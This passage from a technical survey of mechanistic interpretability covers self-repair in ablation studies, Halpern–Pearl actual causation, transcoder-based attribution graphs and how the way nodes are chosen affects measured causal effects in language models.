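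In other cases no alternative value would help, as with $Y = m \cdot n$ on a prompt where $m$ is 0.

Conversely, a value sometimes produces the output even though replacing it has no effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something close to this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. First, they multiplied the layer's output by the final matrix to see how much it added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. Second, they replaced that output with values from 15 other prompts and let everything downstream recompute.

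For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done. This was unexpected, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs that normally push the top answer down also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly adds 10 to the answer's logit, replacing its output might therefore lower the logit by only 3.

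### The self-repair model

McGrath and colleagues reduce this behaviour to a small causal model with one input $u$:

$$x = u, \qquad y = x + f(x, u).$$

Two possible functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when someone sets $x$ to 0. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 if $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so it compensates only when $x$ has the wrong value. In erasure, $f = -x$, so it always cancels $x$. The table shows both for $u = 5$.

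| | Self-repair | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | $x = 5$, $f = 0$, $y = 5$ | $x = 5$, $f = -5$, $y = 0$ |
| Set $x$ to 0 and let $f$ respond | $f = 5$, $y = 5$ | $f = 0$, $y = 0$ |
| Total effect of $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Set $x$ to 0 and hold $f$ at its clean value | $f = 0$, $y = 0$ | $f = -5$, $y = -5$ |
| Direct effect of $x$ | 5 | 5 |

The total and direct effects are the same in both columns, but the clean runs differ. In self-repair, $x$ supplies the entire output of 5. In erasure, $x$ also adds 5, but $f$ removes it, so none of it reaches the output.

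The two cases differ if we set $x$ to 3 instead of 0. The self-repair model then gives $3 + 5 = 8$, while erasure still gives 0. So $x$ is a total cause of $y$ in the self-repair model, and its total effect was zero only because we chose 0 as the replacement. With erasure, $x$ is a direct cause of $y$ but not a total cause, since no value of $x$ changes $y$ as long as $f$ can change in response.

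To say that $x$ "supplied" the output is to treat causation as production, where one event helps to bring about another. Hall distinguishes this from dependence, as Halpern and Pearl report. Production has a natural meaning in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum, so one can read off how much each component added. But the erasure column shows that a large contribution to the sum may have no influence on the result, so production alone is not a good guide to a component's effect on the output either.

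### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl tried to define actual causes in a way that handles backup causes. Their best-known example is a story from Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say she broke it and he didn't.

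The definition has three conditions. The event $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ in a given situation if:

1. (AC1) Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
2. (AC2) Changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ would have prevented $\varphi$, if certain other variables $W$ had been held at suitable values.
3. (AC3) $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions. This stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from being the cause of a forest fire.

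The difficulty is deciding which values count as suitable in the second condition. The 2005 version allows $W$ to take values that it didn't actually have. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw. Then the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws.

The same argument with the names exchanged would make Billy's throw a cause too, so Halpern and Pearl add a requirement, AC2(b). With $X$ at its actual value, $\varphi$ must still hold if any part of $W$ takes its supposed value and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, and then restore the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole.

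AC2(b) is the hardest part of the definition to justify. Halpern describes it as a sufficiency condition, but *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) argues that it doesn't express causal sufficiency, and that the 2005 wording makes this problem worse.

Halpern's 2015 version avoids AC2(b) by allowing $W$ to be held only at its actual values:

$$\text{there are } W \text{ and } x' \text{ such that } [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w_{\text{actual}}] \text{ makes } \varphi \text{ false.}$$

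We can now hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Holding a fact fixed doesn't make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether he throws or not.

To test the 2015 condition by patching, one replaces a node's value, restores some later nodes to their clean-run values, and checks whether the outcome changes. Restoring every other node gives the direct effect. In 2001, Christopher Hitchcock proposed a related test, which follows a single path from cause to effect and holds everything off that path at its actual value. Halpern points out that this test can miss an obvious cause. If A switches on both B and C, and either is enough for D, then D depends on A. But testing either path alone shows no dependence, because the other path is held at its actual value and still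 produces D.

### Applying the definition to self-repair

The definition needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and a list of values that each variable can take. Suppose $x$ can be 0 or 5 and the outcome is $y > 0$, which could stand for "the model prefers the right answer". On the clean run of the self-repair model, $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, so AC1 holds. If we set $x$ to 0 and hold nothing fixed, $y$ stays at 5. But if we also hold $f$ at its actual value of 0, $y$ drops to 0 and the outcome no longer happens, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because the proposed cause is a single variable. So $x = 5$ is an actual cause of the positive output, even though its total effect is zero.

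With erasure, the clean output is 0, so take the outcome to be that $y$ is *not* positive. Setting $x$ to 0 gives $y = 0$ if $f$ responds and $y = -5$ if we hold $f$ fixed. Neither is positive, so $x = 5$ isn't a cause of this outcome. The definition gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

These answers depend on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome under erasure is that $y$ is *exactly* 0, holding $f$ at −5 and setting $x$ to 0 changes it, so $x = 5$ counts as a cause of a result that would have occurred without it. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. All three versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of survival, because with the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote.

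Halpern's remedy is to ignore situations that are much less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote. For erasure, this would exclude a run in which $f$ stays at −5 with nothing to erase. But the run that made $x$ a cause in the self-repair model is also abnormal, because $f$ stays at 0 when its formula gives 5. One could argue that a component that fails to act is more normal than one that acts without a trigger. This works for the toy model, where 0 is a natural default for $f$, but it's hard to see how to apply it to a head whose output is never zero.

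Whether an activation counts as a cause also depends on which replacement values are allowed. If $x$ in the self-repair model can also be 3, setting it to 3 changes the output to 8, so $x = 5$ is a cause of "$y$ is exactly 5" without holding anything fixed. In a real model, almost any change to a head's output at the final position moves the logits a little, so nearly every head there would be a cause of their exact values. The outcome "'Mary' has the highest logit" is less sensitive to small changes. But if the replacement can be any vector, however large, even a head that did very little could change the answer, so researchers also have to restrict the replacements.

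### Two causes at once

In the self-repair model, $f$ acts only after $x$ fails, which philosophers call preemption. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He treats overdetermination as a separate problem, where two causes are active at once and either alone would have been enough, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together.

Suppose a component's output is $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, where the neurons $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves $B$ at 1, so a search that tests one neuron at a time finds neither. Holding other nodes at their clean values doesn't help, because the second neuron is already at its clean value. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two neurons together are the cause and each is only part of it, while under the two earlier versions each is a cause by itself. Finding either kind of cause requires changing two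 nodes at once, and the 2,016 head outputs on the sentence about Mary and John form about two million pairs to test.

Mueller suggests a check that needs less computation, which is to activate inactive components as well as disable active ones. This detects both neurons, for the same reason that denoising can find nodes that noising misses.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that serve the same purpose usually add to each other's effects, so each still makes a measurable difference. He argues that researchers still shouldn't dismiss the problem, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, and a method that overlooks redundant components would then give a biased picture of the model.

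He has better evidence for preemption, but his account of it needs a qualification. He writes that ordinary ablation finds the active component and misses only its backup. In the self-repair model, ablation misses both, since $y$ stays at 5 when we set $x$ to 0. Ablation reveals the active component only if the repair is incomplete. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% suggests that repair is usually incomplete, and they note that automated searches based on ablation therefore still have some signal.

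### Dependence that doesn't carry through

The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence is not transitive. His example comes from Hall by way of Hitchcock. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

Erasure has the same structure. On the clean run, $f$ depends on $x$, because $f$ is −5 only if $x$ is 5. The output $y$ depends on $f$, because with $f$ at 0 and $x$ at 5, $y$ would be 5 instead of 0. Although both dependences are real, $y$ doesn't depend on $x$.

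Mueller takes two sets of conditions from Halpern's later work. Either set guarantees that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. One requires that A can produce every value of B and that every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller thinks this is unlikely for single neurons or heads, because many other components influence B and many paths avoid it. The whole residual stream would be an exception. He recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

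A search for nodes that affect the output may therefore leave out the nodes that explain where an important value came from. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found a circuit of sparse features for this behaviour. It included a feature in attention layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into it, so the circuit didn't explain how the model computes that feature.

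Mueller ran the same method again with one change. Instead of the difference between two logits, the metric was the activation of that feature. The new circuit showed several steps that had been missing:

- features in layer 0 that respond to specific numbers
- features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers in any order
- features in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences.

Another chain starts with features for commas in general and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to every kind of ordered list.

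Mueller labelled the features by hand, so the description of each step is less certain than the arrows. The early features may still affect the prediction, but too weakly to pass the original circuit's threshold. Whether or not they do, changing the metric reveals the missing steps, but it also adds features that may not be worth keeping. One of the added features responds to numbers inside citations, and Mueller suspects that it reflects the texts in his sample more than the general behaviour.

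### Choosing what to hold fixed

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, $x$ can be a cause in the self-repair model without having a total effect, but only because we held $f$ fixed. Whether to hold it fixed depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether disabling a component would stop a harmful answer should let the rest of the model respond, in which case disabling $x$ wouldn't stop it. We should stop the backup from responding if we want to know how the model produced the answer on this run.

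The definition requires only that *some* set of nodes works, so nobody has to choose one in advance, but trying every set is rarely practical. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete even for a single variable, so no known method avoids something close to an exhaustive search in the worst case.

For a transformer, only nodes downstream of the replacement matter. Head 9.9 at position 14 has 27 downstream nodes, counting the 24 heads of the last two layers and the MLPs of layers 9 to 11. That gives $2^{27}$ sets of nodes, or about 134 million, for each replacement value. Head 2.2 at position 5 has 1,080 downstream heads, which form too many sets for any computer to try.

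The answer also depends on which nodes the graph contains. If we leave $f$ out of the self-repair model and calculate $y$ directly from $x$ and $u$, there is nothing to hold fixed, and $x = 5$ is no longer a cause of the positive output. Similarly, a model of the bottle story that contains only the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better. Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead start from a causal model that leaves out whether the effect occurred, and check whether the effect follows from the cause, rather than testing for dependence with other variables held fixed. They claim that this approach handles more cases than any Halpern–Pearl-style definition.

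McGrath and colleagues suggested using actual causality to decide whether the responsible component is the original layer or the parts that compensate for it. Applications to full transformers still seem rare, if any exist. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding and controlling language models, calls comparing a clean run with an altered one the gold standard for finding which components are "causally responsible" for a behaviour. It defines the intervention as changing one component while holding all other causal factors constant. In the self-repair model, this definition gives an effect of 5 if the "other causal factors" include $f$, and 0 if they include only what comes before $x$.

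## Graphs for one prompt and graphs for a task

Some published graphs of a model's computation describe variables, and others describe events. Wang and colleagues' graph for the name task is a task circuit. Its nodes are variables, such as the output of head 9.9 at the final position, and heads are included based on their average effects over many prompts. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and its nodes are the learned features active on that prompt, each with the value it has there.

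Task circuits can also have features as nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how Marks and colleagues estimated every feature's effect on a task metric and kept those above a threshold. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 features account for most of the model's behaviour on the task, while accounting for half of it takes about 1,500 neurons. So graphs for one prompt and graphs for a task differ in the range of prompts they cover, not in how small their nodes are.

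### Building an attribution graph

The method in current use comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG".

MLPs make such an answer hard to trace, because their neurons are nonlinear and each responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that predicts the outputs of all the MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

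$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted MLP output. The JumpReLU function sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token.

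Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they want to explain, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which also copies three things from the original model's run on that prompt:

- the attention weights of every head
- the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream (normalisation)
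- an error term for each layer and position, equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction.

All of these stay frozen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, describes the error terms as unique to the given input. The error terms make the local replacement model reproduce the original model's logits exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

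The graph's nodes are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which one unit of $s$ raises the input to $t$, added up over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Nothing between two features is nonlinear any more, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, calculate all the arrows into a node with one backward pass.

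Suppose a feature receives 1.5 from a second feature, 1.5 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 2.5. Setting the second feature to zero while holding the other inputs fixed would lower the total by 1.5, to 1. The weight of an arrow is therefore the direct effect, within one prompt, of setting its source node to zero, and no reference prompt is involved.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each arrow and divide by the sum for all arrows into the same node. In the example, the shares are 43%, 43% and 14%. If the receiving feature in turn has a 40% share of the input to "DAG", the second feature has an influence of 0.43 × 0.40, or 17%, along this path. With $N$ for the matrix of shares, the influence along paths of every length is

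$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

The default is to keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. These thresholds are conventions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps 80% for features and 95% for arrows. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as highly as one that promotes it.

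### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test it by intervening in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 is 2, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

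Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights frozen in the original model too, so suppressing feature A almost has to lower feature B if the graph has a positive arrow from A to B. Checking whether the change continues from B to C and to the output is more informative. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72.

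They also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests support claims about which features promote or suppress which others nearby, but are weaker evidence about the size of an effect many layers later.

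### What holds only on this prompt

Every arrow weight in the graph depends on the frozen values, which change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and can be far off elsewhere. A measurement of how much the "Digital" feature contributed to the "DAG" output applies only to that run. The feature might contribute a different amount, or nothing, in a sentence about digital cameras.

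Freezing attention also leaves part of this one run unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph has arrows from that "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended there. The name task would have the same problem, since an attribution graph has no arrow for the S-inhibition heads' influence on where the name movers attend.

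A graph for one prompt also omits inactive features. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from the form of a question and −3 from the name Michael Jordan. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. If the prompt instead names Michael Batkin, who is unknown, the −3 disappears and the feature is active at 2 (assuming its threshold is lower). The Michael Jordan graph doesn't show the suppression, even though the suppression is part of why the model answered.

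A feature's arrows can therefore understate its total effect. If someone disables the Michael Jordan feature and lets the original model recompute, the "can't answer" feature, which wasn't in the graph, may switch on and change the output. Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but first they have to know which of millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features active on at least one of the two.

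### The part of a connection that the weights fix

Some of what an attribution graph contains carries over to other prompts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example of the problem they wanted to solve. Patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. That one experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't.

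With an ordinary MLP between the two features, the strength of their connection depends on the slope of the MLP's nonlinear function, which changes with the prompt. A transcoder has no such function between one feature's output and the next feature's input. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ at the same position is

$$\underbrace{z_s(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t})}_{\text{fixed by the weights}},$$

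where $z_s(x)$ is the activation of $s$, $f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}$ is the vector that $t$ uses to read from it. If the second factor is 0.5, the contribution is 2 on a prompt where $s$ is 4, and 0 where $s$ is inactive. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which multiplies the contribution by another factor that depends on the prompt.)

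The same idea can show which tokens activate a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one early GPT-2 small feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames. The scores measure only each token's direct influence on the feature.

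When a head carries the information from position $j$ to position $i$, the contribution has a third factor, the attention weight:

$$z_s(x) \times a_{ij}(x) \times (f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\, W_{OV} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}).$$

If $s$ is 4 and the last factor is 0.5, the contribution is 1.2 when the head's attention weight is 0.6 and 0.2 when it is 0.1. The source feature's activation and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

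Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, developed transcoders independently and call the fixed part "edge invariance". They argue that if the main contributor to a feature is active again on a new prompt, the feature will usually be active too, unless something new suppresses it. This is reasonable for connections at one position, but for connections through heads, the attention must also be similar on both prompts.

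The fixed part can mislead when taken alone. All features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues compared connection strengths with activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among the very strongest positive connections, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. To filter these out, they multiply the fixed weight $V_{st}$ by the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is:

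$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The result is zero for features that never occur together. It is an average over a distribution of text, so a connection that matters in medical records might score near zero on novels. It can also miss suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as the other.

The fixed weights are easier to interpret when we consider only features active on a narrow set of prompts. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts adding two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as those from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features to features for numbers ending in 5.

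### Grouping features with the help of other prompts

A feature's activation on one prompt often doesn't reveal what the feature does. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaks at "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On other prompts it also peaks at "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so its role is to make the model say that word.

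The method starts from the attribution graph of one prompt. A language model writes four or five probe prompts about the same concepts, and fixed rules give each feature a role and a name based on where its activation peaks. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, 458 of 1,182 features were grouped into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Austin" and "say Austin".

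To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model now named Saint Paul. As a control, they amplified and suppressed the same number of random features from the same layers. The table gives the share of pairs where the model produced the start of the new answer.

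| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing features by their influence in the graph instead of by label succeeded on only 4.2% of the pairs for capitals and 4.4% for books. The probes therefore provided information that the single-prompt graph lacked. In 49 swaps to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human-labelled groups 38 times.

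The ICML 2026 abstract of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* lists 45,596 interventions, while the preprint lists 44,596. According to the abstract, the groups have the predicted effect in all four domains, which is a generous description of a success rate of 18.9%. The success rates also use the best of several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair, though the random features had the same advantage. Successful swaps typically multiplied activations by about 2.4 or 6.9, so they show that the groups can steer the answer, but not that the model normally uses them to reach it. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism, and they tested only two-step factual questions.

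### Comparing graphs across sets of prompts

In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) build each graph from many prompts instead of one. They draw one graph for each combination of a task and a way of altering its prompts. Every graph has the same 120 nodes, each the residual stream of GPT-2 small at one layer and position. For each combination, they denoise every node on 100 pairs of prompts. The strength of an arrow between two nodes is the correlation of their effects across the pairs, so it is high when restoring one node helps on the same prompts as restoring the other. The graphs therefore use variation between prompts that averaging would discard.

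To see whether the graphs differ consistently, they drew many resampled graphs for each combination and trained a classifier to tell which combination a graph came from. The table compares this with classifiers given only surface features of the prompts, such as name counts, or only the patching effects used to build the graphs. The graph column shows results for a classifier that uses only the signs of the arrows.

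| Comparison | Chance | Surface features | Patching effects | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways of altering names | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with name counts matched | 50% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four sets from two tasks | 25% | 50% | 76% | 75% |
| Four sets from three tasks | 25% | 76% | 76% | 73% |

In the second row, the graphs clearly contain more than the surface features of the prompts. But they don't give higher accuracy than the patching effects themselves in any row, so they summarise the data without adding information that helps to classify it. The test graphs use different prompts from the training graphs but come from the same few sets, so the accuracies don't show that the method would recognise a task in a new set.

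The arrows need separate testing, since two nodes can have correlated effects without either influencing the other. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri patched the pairs of nodes joined by the 50 strongest arrows and found that the first node's average influence on the second's activation was 0.373, compared with 0.122 for random arrows. But once the second node was already at its clean value, restoring the first as well improved the output by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.073 for random arrows, where results varied widely. The strong arrows tend to join nodes where one influences the other, but they don't reliably show how an effect reaches the output.

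### The case for each kind of graph

Researchers can test claims about a task circuit on new prompts. If the claim is that the induction heads help with the name task, they can write more sentences and measure the heads' average effect. This works well only if the model handles the whole task in the same way, and the comparison of task versions by Rai and colleagues suggests that it often doesn't. They tested 136 pairs of versions across several tasks and models. Even when the circuits in a pair worked on each other's prompts, their median overlap on the Jaccard index was only 0.54, computed for the top 5% of arrows.

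Another objection is that a task circuit may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied six tasks in five models. When the nodes were heads and MLPs, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit did. An average effect can therefore show that a component matters for the name task without showing that it does anything specific to names.

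Hanna and colleagues point out that attribution graphs need no dataset, reference prompt or task-specific metric, so they can reveal steps that nobody thought to test. They also avoid one problem with ablation. In the self-repair model from the last section, an attribution graph would attribute the whole output of 5 to $x$, because nobody disables $x$ and so the backup stays inactive.

A single graph, however, offers no evidence about how common its mechanism is. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are only "locally valid" and fall short of the goal of a graph whose nodes and arrows keep their meaning on every prompt. One way to address this is to draw graphs for many prompts and look for recurring patterns. Franco and colleagues did this for the name task with a related method that needs no replacement model. Their graphs form distinct clusters. In versions of the task in four languages,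 the model reuses many of the same components but often sends different signals between them. Averaging all of these prompts would show the shared components but obscure the differences in signals.

The better graph therefore depends on whether the question is about one answer or a task. An attribution graph is the natural starting point for explaining a puzzling answer, such as a refusal of a harmless request, unless attention is central to the explanation. A claim about a task needs an average over prompts, ideally after checking whether the prompts fall into clusters.

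## What merging or splitting nodes does to their effects

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 heads as its nodes, while an attribution graph for a single sentence can have hundreds of features. How a researcher divides a calculation into nodes determines which effects there are to measure. A merged node can have a large effect even if neither of its parts has one separately, or no effect even if both parts have large ones.

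### Node sets from coarse to fine

One node set is coarser than another if each of its nodes is a group of the other's nodes. The table lists the usual node sets for GPT-2 small and the number of nodes each has on a fourteen-token sentence.

| Node | Positions merged | Positions separate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer (attention and MLP) | 12 | 168 |
| Attention block or MLP block | 24 | 336 |
| Head output | 144 | 2,016 |
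| Query, key, value and output of each head | 576 | 8,064 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 516,096 |
| Learned feature | depends on the dictionary | 14 times as many |

When all positions are merged into one node, replacing head 9.9 replaces its output at all fourteen positions at once. Splitting a head into query, key and value nodes separates the effect of its attention pattern from the effect of what it copies. Kramár and colleagues also keep the head's output as a node, because the head may have the same query on both prompts, and patching that query would then reveal nothing about the head.

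Some of these sets can't be ranked by coarseness. Heads are parts of attention blocks and neurons are parts of MLP blocks, so neither set is coarser than the other. The same is true of a set of whole layers with separate positions and a set of heads with merged positions.

Even "neuron" has more than one meaning. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 24,576 neurons in GPT-2 medium, one for each of the 1,024 entries in the MLP's output vector at each of the 24 layers. Kramár and colleagues count the values inside the MLP, after its nonlinear function, which would give the same model four times as many neurons.

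### What redrawing the graph changes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that splitting or combining nodes shows the same calculation at different levels of detail. The total effect of head 9.9 doesn't depend on how we draw the other nodes. Whether we draw each later MLP as one node or as 3,072, or leave it out of the graph, the experiment overwrites the same vector and the model recomputes the same logits from it.

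This holds as long as the node is still a node in the new graph and the new graph computes exactly what the old one did. The second condition fails when transcoders replace the MLPs without error terms, because transcoders only approximate the MLPs. A head's effect in this model can therefore differ from its effect in the original model.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which other nodes are in the graph. In the earlier graph with C = 2A and B = 3A + C, setting A from 1 to 0 had a direct effect of 3 on B and a total effect of 5. If we leave C out, B = 5A and the direct effect is also 5, the same as the total effect.

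The node set also limits which interventions a researcher can describe. If heads are the smallest nodes, a researcher can't describe replacing only the query of head 9.9. If whole layers are the smallest nodes, layer 9's heads influence layer 9's MLP inside a single node, so the graph has no arrow for that influence.

Merging can also create a loop in the graph. Name mover 9.9 feeds into backup head 10.2, while backup head 9.0 feeds into name mover 10.0. If we merge the name movers into one node and the backups into another, each node feeds the other. We can still overwrite all three name movers and measure the change in the logits, but "the direct effect of the name movers on the backups" describes only the pairs in which the name mover is in the earlier layer.

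Splitting makes new interventions available without changing the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several ways to do it, such as dividing an activation into its mean and the deviation from that mean:

$$n(x) = \bar{n} + (n(x) - \bar{n}).$$

If a node is split into its mean across prompts and its deviation from that mean, patching the mean from a reference prompt has no effect, because the mean is the same on every prompt. The deviation therefore has all of the original node's patching effect. Mean ablation, which replaces a node with its mean, is equivalent to setting the deviation to zero.

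### Three small examples

Write $e(S)$ for the effect of replacing every node in a set $S$ at once, with all the new values taken from the same reference prompt. This is the effect of the node we get by merging the members of $S$. For two nodes $a$ and $b$,

$$e(\{a,b\}) = e(a) + e(b) + \text{cross-interaction}(a,b).$$

The last term is what the separate effects don't account for. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it a cross-interaction, to distinguish it from the interaction between one component and the state of the rest of the model. The table shows the calculation for three metrics, with all reference values equal to 0.

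| Metric | Clean values | Separate effects | Merged effect | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a - b$ | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_1 + v_2$ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| the same, with rotated axes | 2.12, 0.71 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |

With $\max(a, b)$, replacing just one of $a$ and $b$ leaves the other at 1, so the metric stays at 1. Replacing both brings it to 0. This is the overdetermination described in the section on actual causes, and merging the nodes reveals it.

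With $a - b$, the clean metric is 0. Replacing $a$ lowers it to −1, an effect of +1, and replacing $b$ raises it to 1, an effect of −1. Replacing both leaves it at 0, so the merged node has no effect even though $a$ and $b$ each have one. Because there is no cross-interaction, the merged effect is the sum of the separate effects, but it isn't enough to recover them.

The erasure model from the section on actual causes works this way, since one route carries $x$ to the output and another subtracts it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would leave both routes out of an explanation, but only for prompts where they cancel.

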